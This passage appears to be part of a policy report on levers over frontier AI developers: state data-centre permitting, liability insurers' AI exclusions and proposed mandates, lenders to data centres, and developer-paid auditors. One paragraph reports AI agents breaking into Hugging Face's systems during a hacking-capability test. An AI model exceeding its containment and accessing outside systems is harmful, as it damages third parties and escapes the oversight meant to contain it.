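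Texas also lost less growth and tax revenue from the pause than it seemed to, because many of the projects in the queue were never going to be built, as the chair of the state's utility commission had said in June. By August ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests, about 90% of them from data centres, for a total of 474 gigawatts. Record demand on the Texas grid was a little over 90 gigawatts. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT later excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first study.

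Even so, the state had trouble enforcing the order. In October two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that the environmental regulator was still approving some construction permits. The regulator suspended those permits, then shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

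The audit covered electricity, water, noise, tax breaks and ownership, but not how the computers would be used. A developer could pass it and then train any model. But the order showed how quickly a state can withhold power from large data centres, including those that a developer owns and no cloud provider can switch off. A state could in principle attach a safety condition to the same approval. It would have less leverage over a company that could build in another state or generated its own electricity.

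Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep data-centre approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Within two weeks his office let environmental permitting resume, although ERCOT's findings were not due until 10 December. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. The pause on grid approvals still had no public end date in late November, and Hinojosa was due to take office in January.

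## Insurers and the AI risks they cover, exclude and finance

Texan voters could punish a governor who ignored the damage from data centres. A liability insurer has a more direct reason to care about damage than the governor does, because it has promised to pay victims for part of the harm (L in the decision rule), up to the policy's limit. A cloud provider or a chip maker mostly loses money by restraining a developer, but an insurer can save money by doing so. An insurer can also save money by refusing to cover AI, which makes nobody safer, and many insurers have begun preparing to do this.

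### How an insurer regulates its customers

An insurer can charge careless customers more and set a deductible, so that customers bear the first part of every loss themselves. It can also send inspectors, or sell a policy only to customers who take certain precautions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require a second proof of identity at login. If a customer breaks the terms, the insurer can refuse to pay a claim or renew the policy. Some insurers try to make a whole activity safer. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government's road-safety agency did, and they lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

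The more a customer needs the policy, the more this influences them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Iranian oil. In 2012 American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require ships to have this insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Business customers often ask AI developers for proof of ordinary liability cover, but before a developer trains or releases a model, nobody checks whether it could pay for a catastrophe.

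### Trout's model

Insurance can also make customers less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) models when an insurer's influence outweighs this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the paper. A law requiring developers to buy cover could help his employer, although the kind of insurer he recommends might also compete with it.

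The model starts from the care a company would take if it understood all the risks and had to pay for all the harm it did. Real companies usually take less care than that, for reasons such as competition and overconfidence. Buying insurance reduces their care further, an effect called moral hazard, especially if the policy limit is high. The insurer's inspections and conditions then raise it again. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts more than offset the moral hazard.

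Suppose a developer ought to spend $100 million a year on safety, but competition keeps its spending down to $60 million. Once insured, it cuts spending to $50 million. If the insurer's conditions add $25 million, the total is $75 million, and insurance has made the developer safer. If they add only $5 million, the total is $55 million, and insurance has made the developer more dangerous.

The studies of pollution insurance that Trout reviews suggest that covering small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while covering oil spills and leaking storage tanks made them safer. He thinks insurers put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones because inspecting a small customer costs too much relative to what it saves.

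Liability insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm, for example by helping a customer destroy evidence of its own carelessness. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless, because it leaves lawyers less to argue about. Under the more usual negligence standard, courts tend to compare a company's behaviour with industry practice. An insurer covering the whole industry might then oppose a new precaution, because customers that had not yet adopted it would look negligent.

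### Why developers may take too little care

A company is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. Trout asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily pay that much, but many start-ups plausibly could not. The assessment of start-ups uses figures from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion.

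Trout concluded, to his surprise, that this was not the main problem, though he had argued the opposite in earlier work. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

The start-ups have since become much more valuable. At the price of its November 2026 share offer, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, so $20 billion would be less than 2% of its value. But a $1 trillion catastrophe could still bankrupt it. Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could feasibly cover it. If harms far exceeded that amount, a developer could not pay the full damages even with insurance.

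Trout puts more weight on the race for market share. Developers have a commercial reason to fix frequent faults, such as invented answers, because customers notice them. Research on rare catastrophes brings little advantage over rivals, who can copy the results. As evidence of neglect, he cites reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research given higher priority. This evidence is suggestive, but the survey measures opinion, and a company can disband a team and still continue some of its work. An insurer gains nothing from one customer releasing a model before another, so it has less reason to neglect rare risks.

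Developers may also expect the government to rescue them with a bailout, cheap loans, generous contracts or public money for victims. Trout thinks this expectation is becoming more plausible because both American parties treat AI as vital to security and the economy. If the government owned shares in the developers, they would presumably expect a rescue even more. But a disaster could turn the public and regulators against the industry, as happened with nuclear power, and a developer that expects a crackdown has more reason to be careful.

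Trout's last reason is overconfidence. The developer most willing to build a powerful system quickly may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Such a developer is unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily, which is part of his case for requiring it.

### A narrow mandate with a mutual insurer

Trout wants a law requiring insurance from only a few frontier developers, and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need a policy of at least about $2 billion. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating and could not exclude harms such as infrastructure failures or attacks with biological weapons. Developers could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has little reason to restrain the company that owns it.

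He contrasts this with a broad law requiring many companies to hold policies of around $100 million for all sorts of AI accidents. Insurers would compete for the new customers, put little effort into judging the risk in advance and wait to base their prices on claims. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

The market would probably not supply the larger policies by itself. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and that many would probably refuse to cover more than $500 million. He proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies share the risk in a joint pool. The price should not be a serious obstacle for the largest developers. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, less than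 2% of Anthropic's average minimum payments to Amazon.

In a mutual, AI developers would own the enforcer outright. Each member would still want its rivals to be careful, because it would have to help pay for their accidents. The members could also lend engineers who understand the technology, and no outside shareholders would profit from high premiums. But all the members would lose from a rule that slowed the whole industry, so they might be fairly strict with a reckless member and much less willing to admit that their shared approach was dangerous. If new developers could not operate without joining, the existing members could also use safety conditions to keep them out, as Stigler would have predicted.

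### What a policy limit does to the insurer's incentives

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and an insurer covers it for up to $1 billion in damages. If better inspection halved that chance, the insurer's expected claims would fall by $5 million a year (0.5% of $1 billion), while the expected harm to society would fall by $5 billion (0.5% of $1 trillion). An insurer that considered only its expected claims would spend no more than $5 million a year on inspection, even though society would gain 1,000 times as much.

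| Policy limit | Insurer's expected saving per year | Society's expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $5m | $5bn |
| $2bn | $10m | $5bn |
| $20bn | $100m | $5bn |

Even with the largest policy the market can supply, the insurer receives only 2% of the benefit of preventing the accident. If the worst possible accident cost $1 billion, a $1 billion policy would cover all of it, and the insurer would gain as much as society from preventing it. Insurers are therefore much better placed to police accidents that cost millions or a few billion dollars than accidents that could ruin a country.

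The example understates what an insurer might achieve. The insurer can require the developer to pay for precautions, so the $5 million limits only the insurer's own spending. A loss near the policy limit could threaten the insurer's survival, which gives it a reason to spend more than its expected savings. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Precautions against a $2 billion accident may also prevent much larger ones.

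But the premium gives the insurer a reason to keep the customer. At 8% of the $1 billion limit, the developer in the example would pay $80 million a year against expected claims of $10 million, so an insurer that cancelled the policy would give up $70 million in expected profit before its own costs. The insurer would charge that much because it didn't trust the 1% estimate behind the expected claims, and it would still cancel if the danger seemed great enough. Otherwise, it would rather keep the customer and ask for modest improvements, particularly if a competitor would ask for less. A compulsory scheme with a single insurer would remove that competition.

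### The exclusions of 2026

Many insurers have moved to avoid AI risks instead of covering and inspecting them. Most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered it by default, which the industry calls "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy wording, made three optional AI exclusions available (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

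| Form | What it removes from general liability cover when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes harms such as defamation. About 82% of American property and liability policies are based on ISO's wording, according to a law firm cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, so the forms could spread quickly.

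CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups had filed for AI exclusions. They included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Tokio Marine. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most.

Filing for an exclusion gives an insurer permission to use it, but some insurers may never do so. AIG said it had no current plans to use the one it had filed. PYMNTS reported that some exclusions took effect as early as January. In July, a Verisk vice-president who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer interviewed for the same article expected rapid adoption but said that a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell now that nearly every business uses AI.

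W.R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. It removes cover for claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in a lawsuit. Cyber policies have changed less. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, calls them the most stable source of cover for AI risks for now, since many insurers treat an AI-assisted attack as an ordinary cyber attack.

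Insurers have good reason to worry about AI risks. Ordinary insurance works because most customers don't have accidents at the same time. If 5,000 insured companies use the same AI model and one fault costs each of them $1 million, the insurers owe $5 billion at once. An insurer also can't easily see which models a customer uses or how carefully it supervises them. The Geneva Association, an industry think tank, found in 2025 that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability. CSIS considers the insurer's lack of information the most fundamental of these failures.

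### The small market in dedicated AI cover

A few companies sell policies written specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered one since 2018. It agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. Armilla covers faults such as invented answers, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million in coverage, and its customers include the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. It requires customers to meet its own safety standard, and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. This is fairly close to the model of an insurer as a regulator, though on a small scale.

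Frontier developers need far more cover than these companies sell. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, 30 times AIUC's highest limit, to settle a single copyright case. CSIS reports that Anthropic is paying from its own funds. Both developers have reportedly considered captives, the arrangement Trout wants to bar. No outside insurer in this market stands to lose enough from a frontier developer's mistake to spend much on preventing it.

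### Whether exclusions slow AI or move the losses

CSIS argues that insurers' retreat from AI risks will slow the use of AI. For many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, because customers and lenders expect them to have cover. If exclusions become normal at renewal, CSIS expects some companies to avoid AI. The United States would then have strict regulation that no legislature had chosen, and insurers would enforce it by withdrawing cover instead of setting standards.

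CSIS contrasts this with China, where four ministries and agencies issued guidelines in March 2026 telling insurers to support AI and other priority technologies. The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China already sells cover for some AI claims. But if the government orders an insurer to promote a technology, the insurer has something like a dual mandate and may charge too little or inspect too leniently.

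CSIS's remedies include a national database of AI incidents, licensed bodies to verify AI systems, and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the verification proposal, sponsored the research. Under the backstop, the government would pay only after insurers and developers had paid their shares. If the government paid first, insurers would have much less reason to prevent accidents. One industry report suggested private cover of about $500 million, followed by a pool of tens of billions of dollars funded by the AI industry.

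An exclusion slows AI only if the customer knows about it, needs the missing cover and can manage without AI. Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover quietly through definitions and revised forms, so a company might discover the gap only when it makes a claim. Until then, the exclusion gives it no reason to use less AI. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% wanted AI cover and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. These buyers value the protection, but they might still use AI without it.

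Insurance exclusions are more likely to slow AI in businesses whose clients demand proof of cover, such as engineering or medicine. Elsewhere, they probably mainly change who pays for losses. Lack of insurance stopped Iran's tankers because ports would not let uninsured ships unload, but a shop can use an AI assistant for years without anybody asking whether its policy covers the assistant's mistakes.

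The customer often can't pass the loss back to the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers have similar terms, with an exception for some copyright claims. Suppose a small company pays $10,000 a year for an AI system that causes a client to lose $2 million. The company has $200,000 in assets and an ordinary $1 million liability policy. If the policy covers the loss, the client might recover $1.2 million. If the policy excludes AI, the insurer pays nothing and the client recovers at most the $200,000, plus perhaps $10,000 from the developer, so the client bears nearly all of the loss.

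Outsiders with no contract are also exposed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report. Eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged its role, Verisk had confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Such exclusions would protect insurers from similar claims without giving them any reason to check how developers contain their agents. In the decision rule, an insurer that excludes a harm reduces its own L to zero.

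Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is exaggerated. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies were already paying some AI claims and that a dedicated market would develop, as one did for cyber risks. If they are right, exclusions may be a temporary stage before insurers sell the same cover separately. The opinion piece *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI website, urges insurers to cover AI for customers who manage it well instead of excluding it. It treats cyber insurance as proof that such conditions improve a whole industry, a claim that researchers dispute.

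### What cyber insurance taught

In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance for lessons about AI. According to CSIS, they concluded that cyber insurance largely failed as a form of regulation. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, so their security requirements remained shallow and inconsistently enforced. They also routinely reimbursed customers who paid ransoms to hackers, which arguably financed more attacks. Trout cites their finding that insurers reduced customers' liability by hiring lawyers who kept damaging information about breaches hidden, which made it harder for others to learn from the attacks.

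Cyber insurers have nevertheless made money. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, but that year American cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of premiums. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, and later returned to normal. An insurer can make a good profit by charging enough to cover the average customer's claims and excluding the worst disasters, even if it can't tell which customers are careful and doesn't make any of them safer.

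Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have even more trouble judging individual AI developers. Trout accepts much of this but points out that insurers can still base premiums on a company's size and how customers use its products. A developer that deployed AI more widely would then pay more, which might discourage reckless expansion even if the insurer couldn't judge the quality of the developer's safety work. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require standard reports of AI incidents instead of relying on insurers to collect the data.

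### The nuclear exception

Nuclear power is the best evidence for Trout's proposal. Private insurers would not cover American reactors on affordable terms, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act required operators to carry insurance, made clear who was liable and committed the government to covering losses above the private insurance. Insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers less safe. Its ratings broadly agree with the federal regulator's assessments.

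Nuclear insurers' premiums may have reflected the risk of an accident more accurately than official forecasts did. A 1981 study calculated that the premiums implied one serious accident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one for every 20,000 years. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. The high premiums could partly have reflected uncertainty rather than better knowledge, but charging for uncertainty was more prudent than trusting the official figure.

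The insurance did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Afterwards, plant owners realised that an accident at one company could ruin them all. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They also created a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only the institute's members and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

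These inspectors shared the industry's financial interests, which made them stricter with a dangerous member. The same interests could also favour secrecy, because the industry did not want the public to learn how unsafe some plants had been. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle out of court.

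AI would be harder to insure this way. CSIS points out that the nuclear scheme covers about 100 reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in every industry. Trout's mandate partly addresses this problem by covering only a few developers, although their models could still cause harm anywhere. The nuclear mutual also worked alongside a regulator that could revoke a plant's licence, and no American agency has that power over AI developers. Without such a regulator, an AI mutual would have less leverage over a member that ignored it.

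### Life insurers as lenders to data centres

Insurers also invest the premiums they collect, and some of that money now pays for AI. A life insurer may hold a customer's money for decades, so it looks for long-term bonds that pay a steady income. A data centre builder wants a long-term loan it can repay from a tenant's rent. In private credit, the borrower raises money directly from a few large lenders instead of selling bonds to the public.

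A loan's credit rating determines how much of its own capital the insurer must keep in case the loan goes bad. For example, using invented figures, a $1 billion loan might require $10 million of capital at a good rating and $50 million at a poor one. Insurers therefore much prefer highly rated loans. Many data-centre projects have received good ratings before construction was finished.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates US state insurance regulators, is examining those ratings. Lucas, in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*, cites a Financial Times report that the NAIC's review covers the tenants' ability to pay, the clauses that let them leave, and the builders' record of delays and cost overruns. Since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three steps. After an override, an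 insurer might have to hold more capital against a loan it has already made.

Private bonds made up 23.4% of American insurers' bond holdings in 2025, up from 18.3% in 2021. The increase is not necessarily alarming, because private bonds finance many kinds of business and data centres account for only part of them. The NAIC described its review as part of its ongoing work on many types of investment, and it has not said that insurers are in trouble. Insurers also spread their money over many borrowers. But if several data centres depend on the same few AI companies, they could default on their loans together, much as one faulty model could produce thousands of liability claims.

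A lender has a different stake from a shareholder. A three-month halt at Anthropic could cost Amazon billions of dollars on its Anthropic shares, but a life insurer with a loan to a data centre that Anthropic used would lose nothing as long as the tenant kept paying rent. The insurer would not gain from a boom, because the interest it receives is fixed. But it could lose heavily from a lasting limit on AI that made data centres unnecessary and led tenants to use their exit clauses. Like Nvidia, it could tolerate action against one company more easily than a limit on the whole industry.

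Before the 2008 crisis, bond insurers helped to inflate a boom by guaranteeing complicated mortgage investments that they did not properly understand, which made those investments easier to sell worldwide. The opinion piece on the OECD website uses this as a warning against covering AI without demanding information. The bond insurers suffered large losses, so having their own money at risk had not made them careful enough.

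Life insurers and liability insurers are in nearly opposite positions on AI. A liability insurer pays when a customer's AI harms somebody, and it can set conditions in the policy. A life insurer pays when a policyholder dies, so it normally has no say in how a developer trains its models. It could put conditions in a loan to the developer, but those usually protect repayment. A life insurer would lose money in an AI catastrophe that killed many policyholders, such as an engineered pandemic, so it has some reason to support safety rules. But no single insurer could expect its lending terms to prevent such an event.

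Some large groups own both life insurers and liability insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Tokio Marine, which all filed for AI exclusions. It is unclear how much each group has lent to data centres, or whether its investment staff influence the people who decide which AI risks to cover. A group could avoid claims from AI accidents while earning interest from AI's expansion. It would then have a stake in AI but very little L in the decision rule. If it insured developers as well as lending to their data centres, an accident would cost it money on both the insurance and the loans, but so would refusing cover to a developer that could not operate without it.

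## Auditors chosen and paid by AI developers

To know how safe a developer's models are, an insurer or regulator needs someone to inspect the company and report honestly. Several American laws give this job to private auditors. An auditor usually owns no shares in the developer and pays nothing if a model causes a disaster, so most terms in the decision rule are close to zero for it. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose next year's fee by writing a critical report.

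### Regulatory markets and verification organisations

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea behind these laws in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their proposal, the government sets a target, such as a maximum rate for a given type of accident, and licenses private regulators to design their own tests and rules for meeting it. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The government can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients miss the target.

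Supporters of private regulators argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private regulators could keep up because they would compete to find better methods. They might also compete by being lenient, so this approach depends on the government catching those that approve unsafe developers. That is feasible when accidents are frequent, but much harder for catastrophes. If a private regulator oversaw five developers, each with a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe, the government would wait 20 years on average for the first one.

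Fathom, the non-profit behind much of the recent legislation, calls these private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the model keeps the developer, the tester and the standard-setter separate. They are separate legally, but the developer still pays the tester. Fathom itself takes no corporate donations. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary injuries and property damage. In the voluntary cases, developers would seek a certificate for its commercial and legal benefits.

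### Who hires, who pays and what a good report earns

In all of the American schemes below, the developer picks its own auditor.

| Scheme | Must developers use it? | Payment | What the result does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | Relevant in court but not conclusive |
| California AB 1405 | No, but these auditors must register from 2029 | The developer may pay "reasonable compensation" | The auditor reports to the developer |
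| Connecticut pilot | No | The law does not specify | Courts may hear it in some private lawsuits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large developers from 2028 | The developer retains the auditor | The public gets a summary and a redacted report |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, large developers | The developer retains the auditor | An IVO can trigger an emergency review |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help set the standards for their own verifiers. Each IVO must report annually to the state on its methods and any changes in its funding, but not on what it found at particular developers.

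Under an early draft of the bill, if a verifier had certified a model, courts would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped that presumption. A certificate is now worth less to developers, so they have less to gain from finding a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire any verifier.

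AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with Californian law. Auditors can't check their own work or hold a financial interest that would impair their judgement, but a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such an interest. The law also bars individual auditors from seeking a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), extended that ban for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor could accept a job at the developer the day after finishing. This could matter a great deal, because developers can pay people with the right technical skills far more than an auditing firm can.

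Connecticut will approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets each applicant propose its own definition of acceptable risk and the measurements it will use. A verified developer can use the certificate as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but not when the state takes it to court. The developer loses that benefit if it misled the IVO or ignored a required correction. The university institute evaluating the pilot must report by January 2029, which leaves little time to see whether verified models cause less harm.

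Illinois was the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the summary and redacted report must be made public within 30 days, and copies go to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to have a safety framework or undergo audits until a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

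The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would create both kinds of check. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would need an annual audit against their own framework. Those with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework itself was good enough. Under the bill, a framework is good enough if its mitigations leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That gives the IVO a lot of discretion, because reasonable people could put very different values on the benefits and the risk.

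The IVO could demand unredacted records at any time. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, if the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend work on the model. This is the strongest leverage in any of these schemes, though it would belong to the secretary, not the IVO. The bill would also override new state auditing requirements, including those in Illinois, according to the same summary. OpenAI prefers compulsory assessments at the federal level and called California's laws a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive. It may sincerely want independent checks and also prefer dealing with one regulator instead of several.

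Under the California and Connecticut laws, the state can remove a verifier from the scheme for misconduct, and Connecticut can also do so if a verified model causes the kind of harm the verifier was supposed to prevent. But neither law stops a developer from replacing a strict verifier. The ban on payment by result doesn't prevent this, because the developer can pay a fixed fee this year and decide after reading the report whether to hire the same verifier next year.

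### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A similar system existed for years in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Every year, plants that could pollute heavily had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happened when plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

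The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers and the regulator randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the others under the old one for comparison. Over two years, they made several changes for the first group:

- They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, which was higher than the usual market price.
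- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors partly for accuracy.

The researchers also arranged repeat measurements at some of the comparison plants to check the ordinary auditors' accuracy. Those auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

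The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, which would bring the rate to roughly 6%. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, which makes sense if plants expected the regulator to punish extreme violations and let small ones pass.

Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the whole package of changes made auditors report more honestly and made the air and water cleaner. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

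The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. An auditor might have become honest because the plant could no longer fire it, because the higher fee covered proper work, or because somebody might repeat the test. The accuracy payments began later, but by then auditors had also spent a year getting used to the system. A government that copied only the random assignment might not get the 80% reduction.

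### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, are a second case, from a market much closer in size to AI. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the timing of this change. Moody's began charging issuers before its rival S&P did. Until S&P also charged issuers, it gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Once it made the switch, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This is fairly good evidence that who pays affects ratings, although the payment systems weren't randomly assigned and other things changed in those years.

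The mortgage boom is a more famous example but harder to interpret. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. A few large banks brought the rating agencies much of this business and could take a deal to a competitor. But the agencies also used models that badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. Bond insurers made much the same mistake with their own money at risk, so the agencies' fees probably explain only part of the failure.

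The same agencies, paid in the same way, did much better at rating ordinary corporate bonds. One reason may be that thousands of companies issue those bonds, so an agency loses little business if it annoys any one of them. In 2010, concerned about how agencies were paid, Congress ordered a study of a system in which a public board would assign the agency for each complicated security. The Securities and Exchange Commission completed the study but never set up the board.

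### How many clients a verifier can afford to lose

The main defence of auditors who depend on their clients is that they have reputations to protect. A certificate from a verifier that nobody trusts is worthless, so a verifier that hides a fault for one client risks losing all the others. Fathom adds that a government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves unreliable. These incentives are real, but their strength depends on how many clients the verifier has.

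Suppose a verifier earns the same profit from each of its n clients. If it reports a client's serious fault, it loses the profit from that client (R in the decision rule), but if it hides the fault and somebody finds out, it loses the profit from all n clients (F). It therefore has a financial reason to report the fault only if q, the chance of being caught, is above 1/n.

| Number of equal clients | Chance of exposure needed for honesty to pay |
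|---|---|
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |

An accounting firm with hundreds of clients loses little revenue if an honest audit drives one away. Probably fewer than ten companies in the world would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for needing an IVO, and several IVOs would share them. An IVO with three of these clients would have a financial reason to be honest only if it expected at least a one-in-three chance of being exposed for a dishonest audit. That seems high, since a hidden weakness in a model may never cause an accident, or may cause one only after several newer models have replaced it.

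The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. A developer that fired its auditor after a bad report would attract attention, so it might keep the auditor. If the chance of losing the client were only 50%, the threshold for an auditor with three clients would fall from 33% to about 17%. Many auditors also care about telling the truth. Still, with so few possible clients, reputation is likely to be a weaker safeguard in frontier AI than in ordinary accounting. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many existing assessors are small organisations that could easily become financially dependent on AI companies.

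The FRONTIER Act would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a correction that the developer failed to make. This would give an IVO good reason to put any suspected fault in writing. It might also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

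The new office in charge of licensing would have to tell the difference, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* predicts that it will be unprepared and short of resources. The office would be part of the Commerce Department, so it would have something close to a dual mandate, like the export-control bureau. The bill would at least require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry.

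### Copying Gujarat's system for AI

Random assignment and central payment would be fairly easy to adopt. A state could collect a fee from every covered developer, pay the auditors itself and choose each developer's auditor at random from an approved list. R would then be close to zero, because a bad report would no longer affect an auditor's income.

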